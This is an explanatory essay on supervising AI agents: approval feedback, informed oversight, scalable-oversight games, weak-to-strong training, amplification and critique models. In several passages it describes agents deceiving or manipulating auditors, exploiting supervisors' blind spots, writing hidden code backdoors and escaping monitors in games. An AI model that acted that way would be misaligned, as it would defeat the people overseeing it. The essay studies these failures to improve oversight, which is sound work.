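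Imitation prevents one kind of manipulation but not others. A supervisor who has read an agent's earlier work may have absorbed its ideas, and will then pass them on as examples. The agent also copies any long-term planning that the supervisor does. Ngo asked what would make a model think "I should do what the supervisor would do" instead of adopting the supervisor's goal, since both would produce the same answers in training. Hubinger's proposal depends on the first kind of thinking, which rewarding the answers doesn't guarantee.

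### Predicted approval for unfamiliar actions

A model that predicts people's ratings, as Arthur predicts Hugh's, has to generalise to actions that no one has rated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, worried that such a model could infer from many sensible ratings that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity. If it got the quantity slightly wrong, it could predict that people would approve of an action that would kill them.

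Christiano found this implausible because the error would be so obvious. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he discusses Yudkowsky's example of an agent that considers disassembling its user's brain to learn everything in it. He argues that even a mediocre predictor can predict that the user won't approve. He thinks an agent with only a rough idea of what people want will still ask before acting and avoid manipulating them, and can then learn the rest.

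He is probably right about actions that resemble those people have considered, but an agent that searches widely is more likely to find the predictor's errors. Suppose a predictor badly overrates one action in 100,000. An agent that considers ten ordinary actions has about a 0.01% chance of finding one of these errors. An agent that searches a million unusual actions will find about ten, and since it picks the action with the highest predicted rating, it will probably choose one of them. Christiano's *In defense of maximization* says that he had no credible concrete scenario in which maximising approval goes especially wrong, but that he would be more comfortable with systems that didn't use their ingenuity to look for ways to exploit their users.

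Yudkowsky (2015) identified another way for a predictor to go wrong. Suppose a system predicts a person's answers to a hundred questions instead of asking them one after another. The real person would have answered the first 99 before reaching the last, but the simulated person might not have, and so might answer it differently. The virtual dog experiment gives this some support, because people's scores for the same step depended on how the dog had behaved before. A predictor trained on isolated actions would miss this effect, including a supervisor's growing suspicion after watching an agent do several slightly odd things in a row.

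### What an auditor can and can't tell

In the version of process-based supervision that Byrnes assesses, the AI system thinks in isolation, with no time limit, and then proposes a step. An auditor occasionally stops it and judges the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training changes only the thinking that led to that proposal. Byrnes agrees that this solves the intended problem, because an agent that does better by gaining a little money or influence unnoticed would no longer learn to seek more.

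Byrnes also says that the method trains the agent to manipulate auditors. He expects its explanations to grow more elaborate, then more misleading, and eventually to include outright falsehoods wherever the auditors can't check. He accepts Karnofsky's view that overselling a proposal is much less dangerous than talking the auditors into helping the agent escape. But the agent gets better at overselling by learning to model its auditors in detail, and Byrnes worries that this skill could also help it persuade them to let it escape.

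His larger complaint is that the agent might accomplish very little. An agent designing an aeroplane might propose to ask a supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel bolts. This may be the right question, but the auditor hasn't spent months on the design and can't tell it from a thousand similar but useless ones. The agent has no stake in the aeroplane, so it has no incentive to pick the useful question. This complaint is too pessimistic about an agent built on a language model that already tends to ask sensible questions, because the auditor then only has to avoid training that tendency away. However, as training continues, it increasingly favours questions that merely sound expert.

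Proposals to gather information are especially hard to audit. In another of Byrnes's examples, an agent says it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit for laser pulses and asks to buy the official safety standard for $225. The auditor can judge whether the document would settle the question, but not whether the agent already knows the answer. That hardly matters for a $225 purchase, but if the agent said it needed a month of laboratory time to resolve its uncertainty, the auditor would have to either trust it or repeat much of its work.

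## How capable must the supervisor be, and can the agent surpass it?

The auditor who read the request for a $225 safety standard couldn't tell whether the agent already knew the answer. Supervisors will face this problem more often as agents improve, because developers want agents to do things that people can't. A supervisor who has to predict the outcome of each action must therefore keep up with the agent in some respects. Researchers disagree about which respects, and about whether an agent can become more capable than the supervisor who trained it.

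### Knowing what the agent knows

Under Christiano's standard, the supervisor must know everything the agent knows but doesn't need to know more. Suppose an agent has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The supervisor doesn't need to find out which box it is, even if it could with enough research. If the agent's evidence gives a 70% chance that the diamond is in box A, a supervisor with the same evidence and at least as much time to think will approve of choosing A. That is the best choice the agent could make with its evidence, even if the diamond turns out to be in B.

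This is much less than a designer needs to know to give an agent a goal for the distant future. The designer would have to decide which futures are good, including some stranger than anything people have thought about. But a supervisor who falls behind the agent can no longer control what the agent learns. If the supervisor doesn't have the agent's evidence and rates both boxes equally, the agent has no incentive to use what it knows.

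One might expect a more intelligent supervisor to meet the standard automatically. Christiano's problem of *informed oversight* is that it may not. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem for a strong agent B that supervises a weaker agent A. Let U(y) be the real value of an action y to the supervisor, and B(y) the score the supervisor gives it. The scores encourage A to do its best if they are an *efficient* estimate relative to A, meaning that A can't predict which way they are wrong:

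E_A[U(y) − B(y)] = 0 for every action y

E_A is the average according to A's own beliefs. Suppose an agent that defends a company's network can make any one of ten changes to the settings. Nine are worth 10 each, and the tenth lets in an attacker and is worth −10. All ten look alike to the supervisor, so each gets the average score of 8. The scores are right on average, but the agent knows which change is harmful and can predict that the score for that change is 18 too high. Training on these scores doesn't discourage the harmful change, however clever the supervisor is.

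An agent can know more than a smarter supervisor because it has learned from a huge number of training attempts, while the supervisor sees each proposal for the first time. The agent may have learned that something works without learning why, in which case it can't explain it to the supervisor.

The supervisor could reject anything they don't understand, but that would rule out some actions that work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. By the time a stronger supervisor has worked out why one of these actions succeeds, a stronger agent may have found others that are even harder to understand. The supervisor could instead approve an action because it has worked before, but that means judging by results again, and a good record is weak evidence against harm that takes longer to appear.

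Supervisors also need to do more than ask how much they would approve of an action if they had thought of it themselves. People who devise a sophisticated plan usually know why it should work, but an agent finds its plan by searching for high scores, and the plan may score well because of a flaw in the scoring.

As in Filan's story about the chemicals, training can lead an agent to such a flaw even if the agent isn't clever and isn't trying to deceive anyone. A supervisor therefore has to withstand training as well as be more capable than the agent. If training changes the agent gradually, a supervisor helped by a slightly earlier version might catch the problem as it develops, but only if the agent does something that looks wrong before it reaches the flaw.

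### An accelerator that nobody understands

Christiano illustrates the drawback of caution with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. If they approve it, they are relying on observed outcomes, and their foresight no longer limits what the agent learns.

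How hard this choice is depends on how safe and reliable a trial would be. If the worst outcome is an accelerator that doesn't work, people may reasonably build a small one and test it. A trial is much less useful if the design could fail disastrously, or if the AI also controls the instruments that measure its success. Competition also makes refusal harder. Christiano has said that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem, because a developer who would like to go slowly would fall behind others who don't.

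Shah hopes to avoid the dilemma by keeping the supervisor more capable than the agent. The supervisor might be a person assisted by many models, so an agent could be superhuman and still be less capable than its supervisor. The agent could invent new strategies, provided the supervisor would have thought of them given enough time. Developers would still need the agent because the supervisor is slow. A supervisor might spend a week assessing one accelerator design, while an agent trained on many such assessments might produce a good design in minutes.

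The supervisor may not have to be much more capable than the agent. Someone who judges single actions can notice a mistake and correct it before the next action, whereas a mistake in a fixed goal affects everything the agent does. Developers could start with a person and a weak model and improve both together. But this assumes they have solved informed oversight, so that the agent has no relevant knowledge hidden from the supervisor.

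Shah conceded that his case for myopic training depends on the supervisor's lead over the agent. If the agent is to become more capable than its supervisor, developers have to hope that what it learns from actions the supervisor can judge will carry over to actions the supervisor can't. He saw little reason to expect this learning to carry over better with myopic training than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

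Ngo had also mostly been thinking of supervisors more intelligent than their agents, but he still doubted that they could judge new strategies without looking at results. The accelerator example partly supports him. A more intelligent supervisor might follow the argument for the design and find an error in it, but if the design depends on how matter behaves under conditions nobody has tested, someone still has to run the experiment. Shah's position is stronger where the relevant facts are already known, as in most programming and much engineering. Ngo thought the answer depended on what happens when people use models to make a supervisor more capable.

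### Is judging easier than inventing?

Lindner is more optimistic that agents can surpass their supervisors. He told Filan that he finds it much easier to evaluate a research proposal than to come up with one, and that students often bring him ideas he thinks are great but would never have had. He therefore expects that an agent trained myopically on his approval could become a much better researcher than he is, and that approval from better researchers would improve it further. He hopes such an agent would provide many of the benefits of superhuman AI, such as automating alignment research, with much less risk, though he doesn't claim it would match an agent trained on outcomes with a well-specified reward.

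For some tasks, checking an answer is far easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check 83 × 97 with one multiplication. A computer can likewise check a formal proof line by line, however ingenious the proof is.

These checks apply to finished work, though. A mathematician who has to approve the opening lines of an unfinished proof must guess whether they will lead to a complete one, and a supervisor giving approval feedback usually has to make the same kind of guess. Judging is easiest when the result can be checked reliably, but outcome-based training also works well in those cases, as DeepSeek's results in mathematics showed. Approval feedback is therefore often most needed for tasks that are hard to judge.

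Lindner's own example is one of the doubtful cases. The correlations of 0.02 and 0.17 that Si and colleagues found suggest that an adviser may be excited by an idea without knowing whether it will work.

Even a mediocre supervisor can gain a lot by choosing from many proposals. Suppose an agent writes 100 proposals and the supervisor picks the one they rate highest. If ratings and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the expected quality of the pick is about 2.5 × r standard deviations above the average proposal, because the highest of 100 ratings is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean rating.

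| Correlation between rating and quality | Expected quality of the pick, in standard deviations above average | Share of proposals that fall below that quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 52% |
| 0.17 | 0.43 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 99% |

If the supervisor's own ideas are about as good as the agent's average proposal, a correlation of 0.5 is enough to make the proposal the supervisor picks much better than what they would usually come up with. This supports Lindner. But the calculation assumes that the supervisor's mistakes are random, whereas an agent trained on the ratings learns to produce whatever the supervisor overrates.

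*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this objection to the use Lindner has in mind, arguing that optimisation will concentrate agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of plain mistakes and 10% of subtle ones. An untrained agent makes 50 plain mistakes and 5 subtle ones, and the reviewer catches about 83% of them. If training removes 45 of the plain mistakes and none of the subtle ones, the agent makes 10 mistakes instead of 55, but the reviewer catches only half of them. Anyone who still relies on the reviewer's earlier catch rate will be too confident in the work.

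The paper also argues that agents may make mistakes unlike human ones, and that their solutions may rest on arguments people can't evaluate. Agents that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes as each other, so a second agent's agreement provides less evidence than a second person's would. Even if each piece of research is correct, people could combine the pieces into an overconfident judgement that a system is safe. These are arguments rather than measurements, but they weaken any case based only on the feeling that judging an idea is easier than having one.

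Lindner deals with long plans by shortening what the supervisor has to judge. A supervisor might stop an agent after an hour and consider whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and evaluating the result. Better supervision could then make longer intervals safe. Shorter intervals make the evidence easier to review, but the supervisor still has to predict whether an approach that looks good after an hour will succeed.

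### What happens as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly supervision fails as the agent pulls ahead. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side, called Houdini, tries to evade supervision, and the other, called the Guard, tries to prevent this. They rated the models with Elo scores, which chess players use to predict who will win:

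P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

H and G are the two sides' ratings in that game. A Guard rated 400 points below Houdini wins about 9% of the time. Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results to estimate how much each side's rating in a game rises with its general rating. They then estimated how often supervision would succeed if the agent's general rating were 400 points above the supervisor's.

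| Game | The supervisor's task | Who gains more from greater general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mafia** | Find the secret killer among the players | Supervisor | 13.5% |
| **Debate** | Decide which of two arguing models is right | Supervisor | 51.7% |
| **Backdoor Code** | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | Agent | 10.0% |
| **Wargames** | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Supervisor | 9.4% |

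At this gap, debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. Debate looks much better than the other games, but a random player almost never wins those.

The estimates are extrapolations, not measured failure rates. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis didn't succeed much more than half the time against the weakest Guards, so a 10% success rate for the Guard must describe models well beyond those that played. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but were no better at hiding them. The models cheated because they were prompted to, and another model decided whether the AI in the story had escaped. The players were also much weaker than today's models, which may not follow the same trends. The study is better evidence that the effect of a capability gap depends on the task than for any particular percentage.

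The figures account for help from intermediate supervisors. In *nested* oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next, and every stage has to succeed. Suppose the supervisor has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable agent, each side's rating in the game rises one point for every point of general ability, and the final agent is 500 points more capable than the first supervisor.

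| Stages | Chance that each stage succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |

Adding stages makes each one safer by narrowing the capability gap, but it also gives the process more chances to fail. In this example, the best plan has two stages and still usually fails. Engels and colleagues find that one stage is generally best if the agent has the advantage when it and its supervisor are equally capable. Shah's plan would avoid the gap altogether, but in the same example, a supervisor 100 points more capable than the agent would still lose about 15% of the time.

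### Can a weaker supervisor teach a stronger agent?

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., OpenAI, 2023) found that a larger model trained on a smaller model's answers can become more accurate than the smaller model. This seemed to offer a way to train agents that surpass their supervisors. Later work has helped explain where the improvement comes from.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. Each supervisor first trained on correct answers for the task, then supplied its own answers to train the student.

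| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's answers | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% |

The students ended up 3.3 points more accurate than their supervisors, but less accurate than they would have been if trained on correct answers. The supervisors were smaller than the students but had started out more accurate, so they were not weaker in every respect.

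Burns and others explained such gains by what the student already knows. The student can learn from even imperfect answers which task to perform, and then use knowledge that the supervisor lacks. Goel and colleagues found evidence for this in questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct answers got right. Students trained by the supervisor answered 71.9% of these correctly. But they also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct answers got wrong, so they must have learned something from the supervisor as well.

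Students therefore gained most when they and their supervisors made different mistakes. To measure this, Goel and colleagues compared how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and make independent mistakes will choose the same answer about 65% of the time. If they instead agree 80% of the time, κ is about 0.42. Across the experiments, the correlation between κ and the student's improvement was −0.85, but it fell to −0.35 after the researchers adjusted for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Similarity therefore seems to matter, but much less than the first figure suggests.

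A judge's similarity to the model it judges may also affect its verdicts. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family, Qwen2.5-7B, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Every judge favoured models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. They did not vary a model's similarity while holding its ability fixed, so they haven't shown that similarity causes the favouritism.

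A supervisor who shares an agent's mistake can't correct it, and training on that supervisor's approval will reward the mistake. The ten network settings show how a supervisor can lack knowledge that the agent has, but in this case both lack the same knowledge and neither notices.

Greater capability may make this worse. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the overlap expected by chance at their accuracy. They compared only models from different developers, so using another company's model as the supervisor may not prevent shared errors. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models available by early 2025, and they don't know why the mistakes are converging.

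Weak-to-strong training is also an easier problem than supervising an agent's actions. The student learns from a fixed set of answers to short questions, so it can't search for answers that the supervisor would wrongly approve, and nobody has to predict the consequences of a long plan.

### Training a Go program on an amateur's judgement

Filan has suggested an experiment that would come closer. He would train a program like AlphaGo, using as approval the position estimates of an amateur Go player of about 5-dan strength, who is very good but much weaker than a professional. Researchers could then have the program play to measure how far it surpassed the amateur. Training would need far more judgements than a person could give, so an existing Go program of the same strength could replace the amateur. The supervisor could also have some help, such as exploring how the game might continue.

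Lindner liked the proposal and thought a myopic program might become significantly superhuman if the approval it received was good enough. He expected it to miss some exceptional moves, and had thought Move 37 was one of them. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, was less sure about Move 37. Lee Sedol was away from the table when AlphaGo played it, and he studied it at length when he came back. Commentators found it strange but soon began to see its point. Filan thought a 5-dan amateur would have scored it low in advance, though a top professional of the time might not have.

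Some opening moves may be harder to judge. Filan described moves that look bad because the opponent has an obvious reply, but the program then answers that reply in a way people hadn't considered. After two more such exchanges, the first move makes sense. He thought that looking about ten moves ahead would often be enough to see this, in a game that typically lasts around 200 moves.

These reactions support Lindner's view that people can recognise good moves they wouldn't have invented. But Lee and the commentators already knew that a very strong program had chosen Move 37, which gave them a reason to look for its merits. A supervisor during training would have to pick out such a move from many strange ones, most of them bad.

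In related work cited by Goel and colleagues, Zhang and others (2024) trained chess models that outperformed the people they learned from. This shows that a model can surpass its human teachers in a long game, but the work didn't test approval feedback.

In the simplest version of the Go experiment, the approval for each move is the amateur's true chance of winning from there. The theorem in the MONA paper suggests that the program should then play at least as well as the amateur, and probably better. But it would undervalue a move that works only with a follow-up the amateur would miss. AlphaGo could learn such moves because its estimates improved as it played against stronger versions of itself. The amateur's estimates would stay the same however strong the program became, so the program could learn those moves from approval only if its supervisor improved too.

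## Can amplification and recursive reward modelling produce a capable enough supervisor?

*Amplification* means making a stronger supervisor by letting a person consult many copies of a model. For example, an amateur scoring a Go program's moves could try several replies to a strange move, use a copy of the program to assess each resulting position, and only then score the move. If these scores are better than the program's own initial scores, the program can be trained on them, and the amateur can consult the improved program next time. *Iterated amplification* repeats this cycle of consulting and training.

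AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned in a similar way, as Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei observed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). It searched through possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network would have picked alone, and it trained the network on the results. But the outcome of each game also provided a check on those moves. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for work that offers no quick check, such as economic policy, where the only standard is how a person chooses to break up a question and combine the answers.

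### One round of the loop

Suppose a sales agent proposes an email, and a person must decide whether it should be sent. The person splits that question into subquestions, such as whether the price is right, gives each one to a separate copy of the current model, and uses the answers to judge the email. A new model then trains on many such judgements until it can make similar ones by itself, and copies of the new model answer the subquestions in the next round.

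At the start the model's answers are random, so the person can make only the judgements that need no help. The model learns these easy judgements. Once it can handle the easy parts, the person can make slightly harder judgements, and the model learns those too. This process works as long as the person and copies of the model together do better than one copy alone.

Christiano and colleagues argue that amplification needs only a small gain from collaboration. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from their answers. The copies can work one after another if the task can't be done in parallel. They also have no rival agendas, because each is trained only to answer the question it receives. That advantage is less certain than it looked in 2018, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents have since cooperated in an attack that nobody asked for.

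### Imitation and approval

The new model can learn by imitating the amplified supervisor's answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this *imitative amplification*. As a safeguard, the paper's proposal also has the person and the copies inspect the model from time to time during training.

The model can instead learn from approval. Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a system in which one learner proposes actions, which are usually carried out without review. In about 1% of cases, another learner may challenge the proposal. A person then uses more agents of the same kind to look for faults, and scores both the proposal and the challenge. The proposer trains only on these reviewed cases, so a small number of careful reviews can influence all of its actions.

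Approval lets the model take actions the supervisor would not have thought of, but it can reward actions that Christiano calls "ineffective but criticism-proof". Hubinger preferred imitation for that reason. Imitation is awkward, though, for tasks that models do better than people or can do only in a very inhuman way. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would need a reward learned from the amplified supervisor.

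### Should the agent send this contract offer?

Suppose the agent has drafted a contract offer, and the supervisor has to decide whether the agent should send it. The person splits this question into five, splits each of those into five, and then splits each of the resulting questions into five again. The table shows one branch.

| Level | Example | Number of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision** | Should the agent send this contract offer? | 1 |
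| **After one split** | Can the company deliver by the promised date? | 5 |
| **After two splits** | Will the factory have enough parts in time? | 25 |
| **After three splits** | How many of the parts in stock has the company promised to other customers? | 125 |

The total is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 judgements. At ten minutes each, they would take one person 26 hours, which is far too long to spend on every offer an agent drafts in training.

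Iterated amplification reaches the same depth without working through the whole tree each time. In the first round, the person uses five copies to answer a question, which takes six judgements, one by the person and one by each copy. Once a new model has learned to reproduce the results, each copy can do in one step what took six judgements. The next round is worth 1 + 5 × 6 = 31 judgements, and the one after that 1 + 5 × 31 = 156. The model can answer without keeping the tree in any form, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it will generally find its own method, perhaps by treating the question as a whole.

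Mistakes can build up on the way. Suppose the decision is sound only if all 125 answers at the bottom are right, and each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

0.98¹²⁵ ≈ 0.08

So the supervisor has a fully correct set of facts only about 8% of the time, even though each answer is very reliable. Asking several copies or checking the answers can change this a great deal:

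| How the supervisor gets each answer | Wrong answers | Chance that all 125 are right |
|---|---|---|
| One copy answers | 2% | 8% |
| Three copies vote, and their mistakes are independent | 0.12% | 86% |
| Three copies vote, but half of each copy's mistakes are ones that all three make | 1.03% | 27% |
| One copy answers, and a checker corrects 90% of the mistakes without adding any | 0.2% | 78% |

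Copies of one model probably share most of their mistakes, so a vote among them may help even less than the 27% suggests. Checking the same fact in a different way would be better, for example by comparing the stock count with the purchase records.

Real decisions are also less sensitive to errors than this calculation implies. If the order needs 100 parts and the company has 5,000 to spare, the decision doesn't change when a copy reports 4,900. But a mistake about whether the contract makes the company liable for unlimited damages could ruin the company. A person who sees only the summarised answers may not know which mistakes matter.

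### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents trained with a reward model help people evaluate the next, more capable agent. For example, nobody could read the thousands of novels needed to train a novel-writing agent, but simpler agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People could train each of these helpers by the same method. The helpers' work has to be easier than the work they help to evaluate, or the next agent could never become more capable than they are.

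Leike and colleagues regard recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification, but one where the supervisor can wait for results. After the agent sends the contract offer, the helpers examine what follows, such as the signed contract, the costs and any complaints, so nobody has to predict whether the customer will sign. Leike and colleagues prefer this to myopic training, which they think limits the agent's ingenuity.

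However, waiting for results restores the incentive that MONA removes, because the agent can influence what the helpers later find. Some results also come too late to wait for. Leike and colleagues include the introduction of a new gene into an ecosystem, which has delayed effects, among the outcomes that people can't evaluate directly. Helpers would have to forecast those effects, just as they would in amplification. A developer could also use the same helpers to judge actions in advance. Leike and colleagues suggest myopic agents as possible building blocks for iterated amplification.

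Whether the helpers judge actions or results, their list of things to check must be complete. If nobody checks that the delivery date is realistic, the agent may learn to promise whatever date wins the order. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent write the list and another look for omissions, or judging the list by how things turn out. They leave open whether one agent's mistakes will cause larger ones in the next. Using several agents together, or training some to look for mistakes, might reduce errors instead of passing them on.

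Even complete and accurate checks may not be enough. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) points out that people would also need tools for looking inside the reward model and the agent, in case either behaves deceptively.

### Puzzles that a program can split

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle. In one, a fixed rule rearranges 64 items, and the model has to predict where an item will be after the rule has been applied many times. To find its position after 40 rearrangements, one can find its position after 20, then find where an item in that position will be after 20 more. A program, rather than a person, split each question into smaller ones, and another model learned to imitate the program so that the researchers could consult it less often.

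The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. They needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. If the same holds for real work, a person's time would be much more productive when spent showing how to break up problems than when spent solving them.

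Each extra level reduced accuracy slightly, because the amplified system needed several right answers from the level below. The program could catch some mistakes, and it returned a question mark instead of guessing when the answers to its subquestions were inconsistent. The experiment shows that the loop can be stable and efficient without access to the correct answers. As Christiano and colleagues say, it gives no evidence on whether people can split real tasks, because every puzzle came with a known way to split it.

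### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried splitting up a real task, summarising novels. Their model, a version of GPT-3, could read only about 1,500 words at a time, so it summarised a novel passage by passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People wrote some example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries. They didn't need to read the book, because they judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Having people read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

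The training was myopic, with a separate reward for each summary. Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, and paid two people to read each one. These readers gave a score of 6 out of 7 to more than 5% of the best model's summaries, and a score of 5 to more than 15%. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events.

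Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model reported a proposal of marriage. A person judging the summary at the next stage saw only the reported proposal, so a faithful summary of the mistake would have earned a good score. An advantage of splitting the work is that a suspicious reader could have traced the claim back to the original passage, but nothing in the summary would have aroused suspicion.

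Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need this method to summarise one. The build-up of errors still matters to any supervisor who works from reports. Errors built up here even though the subquestions were almost identical and a simple program could produce them.

### Models that point out mistakes

A model can also help by criticising another model's work, leaving the person to decide whether the criticism is right. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find faults in short summaries, with or without eight critiques from a model. People with the critiques found about 50% more faults. When a summary's writer had planted a flaw in it, people found that flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The critiques did not seem to make people much more gullible, since the summary writers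 considered 71% of the faults reported with critiques valid, compared with 73% of those reported without.

Saunders and colleagues found that the models were better at judging whether an answer had a flaw than at writing a critique that explained it, and saw no clear sign that this gap was closing in larger models. The critiques seemed to leave out problems the models could detect. This matters for amplification because a person can't combine subanswers that the model doesn't write down.

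In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to review code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into model-written code so that other people could tell whether a critique had found them. When the bugs were a model's own mistakes, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each critique.

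CriticGPT also found faults in work that a person had already rated flawless. Most of this work wasn't code, although researchers had trained the critic to review only code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person who saw the critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. In a separate test without critiques, a second person gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The gap overstates how much the critiques helped people find faults, because the critic also chose which answers people rechecked.

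The critic's main drawback was that it invented bugs. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also included more invented ones. People working with the critic wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than the critic did alone. So a real checker is worse than the one in the contract example, which never turned a right answer into a wrong one.

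McAleese and colleagues did not train a new model on the improved feedback, so they don't know whether such a model would write better code. They describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and don't know whether it can support further steps.

### Criticising the criticism

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether further levels help. They proposed that judging a critique may be easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique may be easier still. They gave 32 graduates questions from Chinese exams. Some people answered the questions directly. Others compared two answers, two critiques of those answers, or two critiques of the critiques, and then gave their own answer. The table shows the results for 64 school mathematics questions.

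| What the person did | Accuracy of one person | Accuracy of a vote with the same total effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered the question** | 66.3% | 85.9% |
| **Compared two answers** | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| **Compared two critiques** | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| **Compared two critiques of critiques** | 93.8% | 93.8% |

Most of the improvement in the middle column comes from extra work, because each judgement at the bottom also draws on the work of six other people. A simple vote among seven people who answer the question directly is right 85.9% of the time. Critiques add about 8 points to that, or five questions out of 64, and they added about 10 points in an English exam. These gains are useful but much smaller than the full rise from 66.3% to 93.8%.

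Critiques of critiques stopped helping when a model wrote the answers and critiques. On harder mathematics questions, people working alone were right 43.8% of the time, and the model, Qwen2.5-72B, was right 63.3% of the time. People who compared the model's answers reached 68.8%, and those who also saw its critiques reached 70.3%. With critiques of critiques, accuracy fell to 65.6%. There were similar drops with a smaller model in mathematics and in an English exam. Each drop amounts to only one to three questions, so they may be due to chance, but the results give no reason to expect that adding levels will keep helping. Wen and colleagues also found that models were notably weak at higher-level criticism when no people were involved.

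People did better with the model's help than either they or the model did alone, on questions too hard for most of them. This is encouraging because amplification needs that to get started. The exams don't show whether it would still hold after several rounds of training.

### Can a forecast be split into parts?

All of these experiments test judgements about answers or finished work, whereas approval feedback needs predictions. Some predictions are easy to split. Leike and colleagues give the example of estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark, by asking how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year and how long a pineapple stays in storage. If the answers are 6 million, 2 and two weeks, the estimate is

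6,000,000 × 2 × 2/52 ≈ 460,000

Someone who has no idea of the total can look up the population and make reasonable guesses about the rest. Splitting the question also shows which guess to improve, because doubling the storage time doubles the answer.

Christiano and colleagues apply the same approach to a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Learning from results would mean waiting ten years for each piece of feedback. A supervisor could instead ask how many people use the current system, whether the trend will continue, where bottlenecks would form, and what similar projects have cost. The supervisor would then decide how much weight to give each consideration, such as present costs against later ones. Many of these subquestions are about the present or the past, so the supervisor has less to predict.

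But separate forecasts can be hard to combine. Suppose an order will arrive on time only if the parts, the factory and the delivery firm are all on schedule, and the forecast for each is 90%. The chance that the order arrives on time is about 73% (0.9³) if delays are independent, 90% if a single transport strike would cause all of them, and 70% if they never coincide. Copies that each consider one part can't tell the supervisor which case applies, so someone also has to ask how the delays are related. The possible range is much wider for a plan with many steps.

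### Judgement that comes from experience

Other predictions may not split into subquestions. An experienced salesperson may sense from the tone of a reply that a customer has lost interest, without being able to say why. Subquestions about the customer's budget and competitors' prices won't supply that knowledge. An agent that has sent a million emails could have much more of this kind of experience than any salesperson. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano gives the example of an agent that flies a drone. Training the agent on how well it flies is much easier than having it explain why a particular motor command is right.

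Wu and colleagues also point out that a novel may suggest growing love or resentment through many small details, each too minor to appear in its chapter's summary. The theme is then missing from the final summary, even if every chapter summary is good. They suggest that a model could learn to split the work better than their fixed method does, but doubt that this would solve the whole problem. Someone could ask whether each chapter contains any sign of resentment, but only if they already suspected it.

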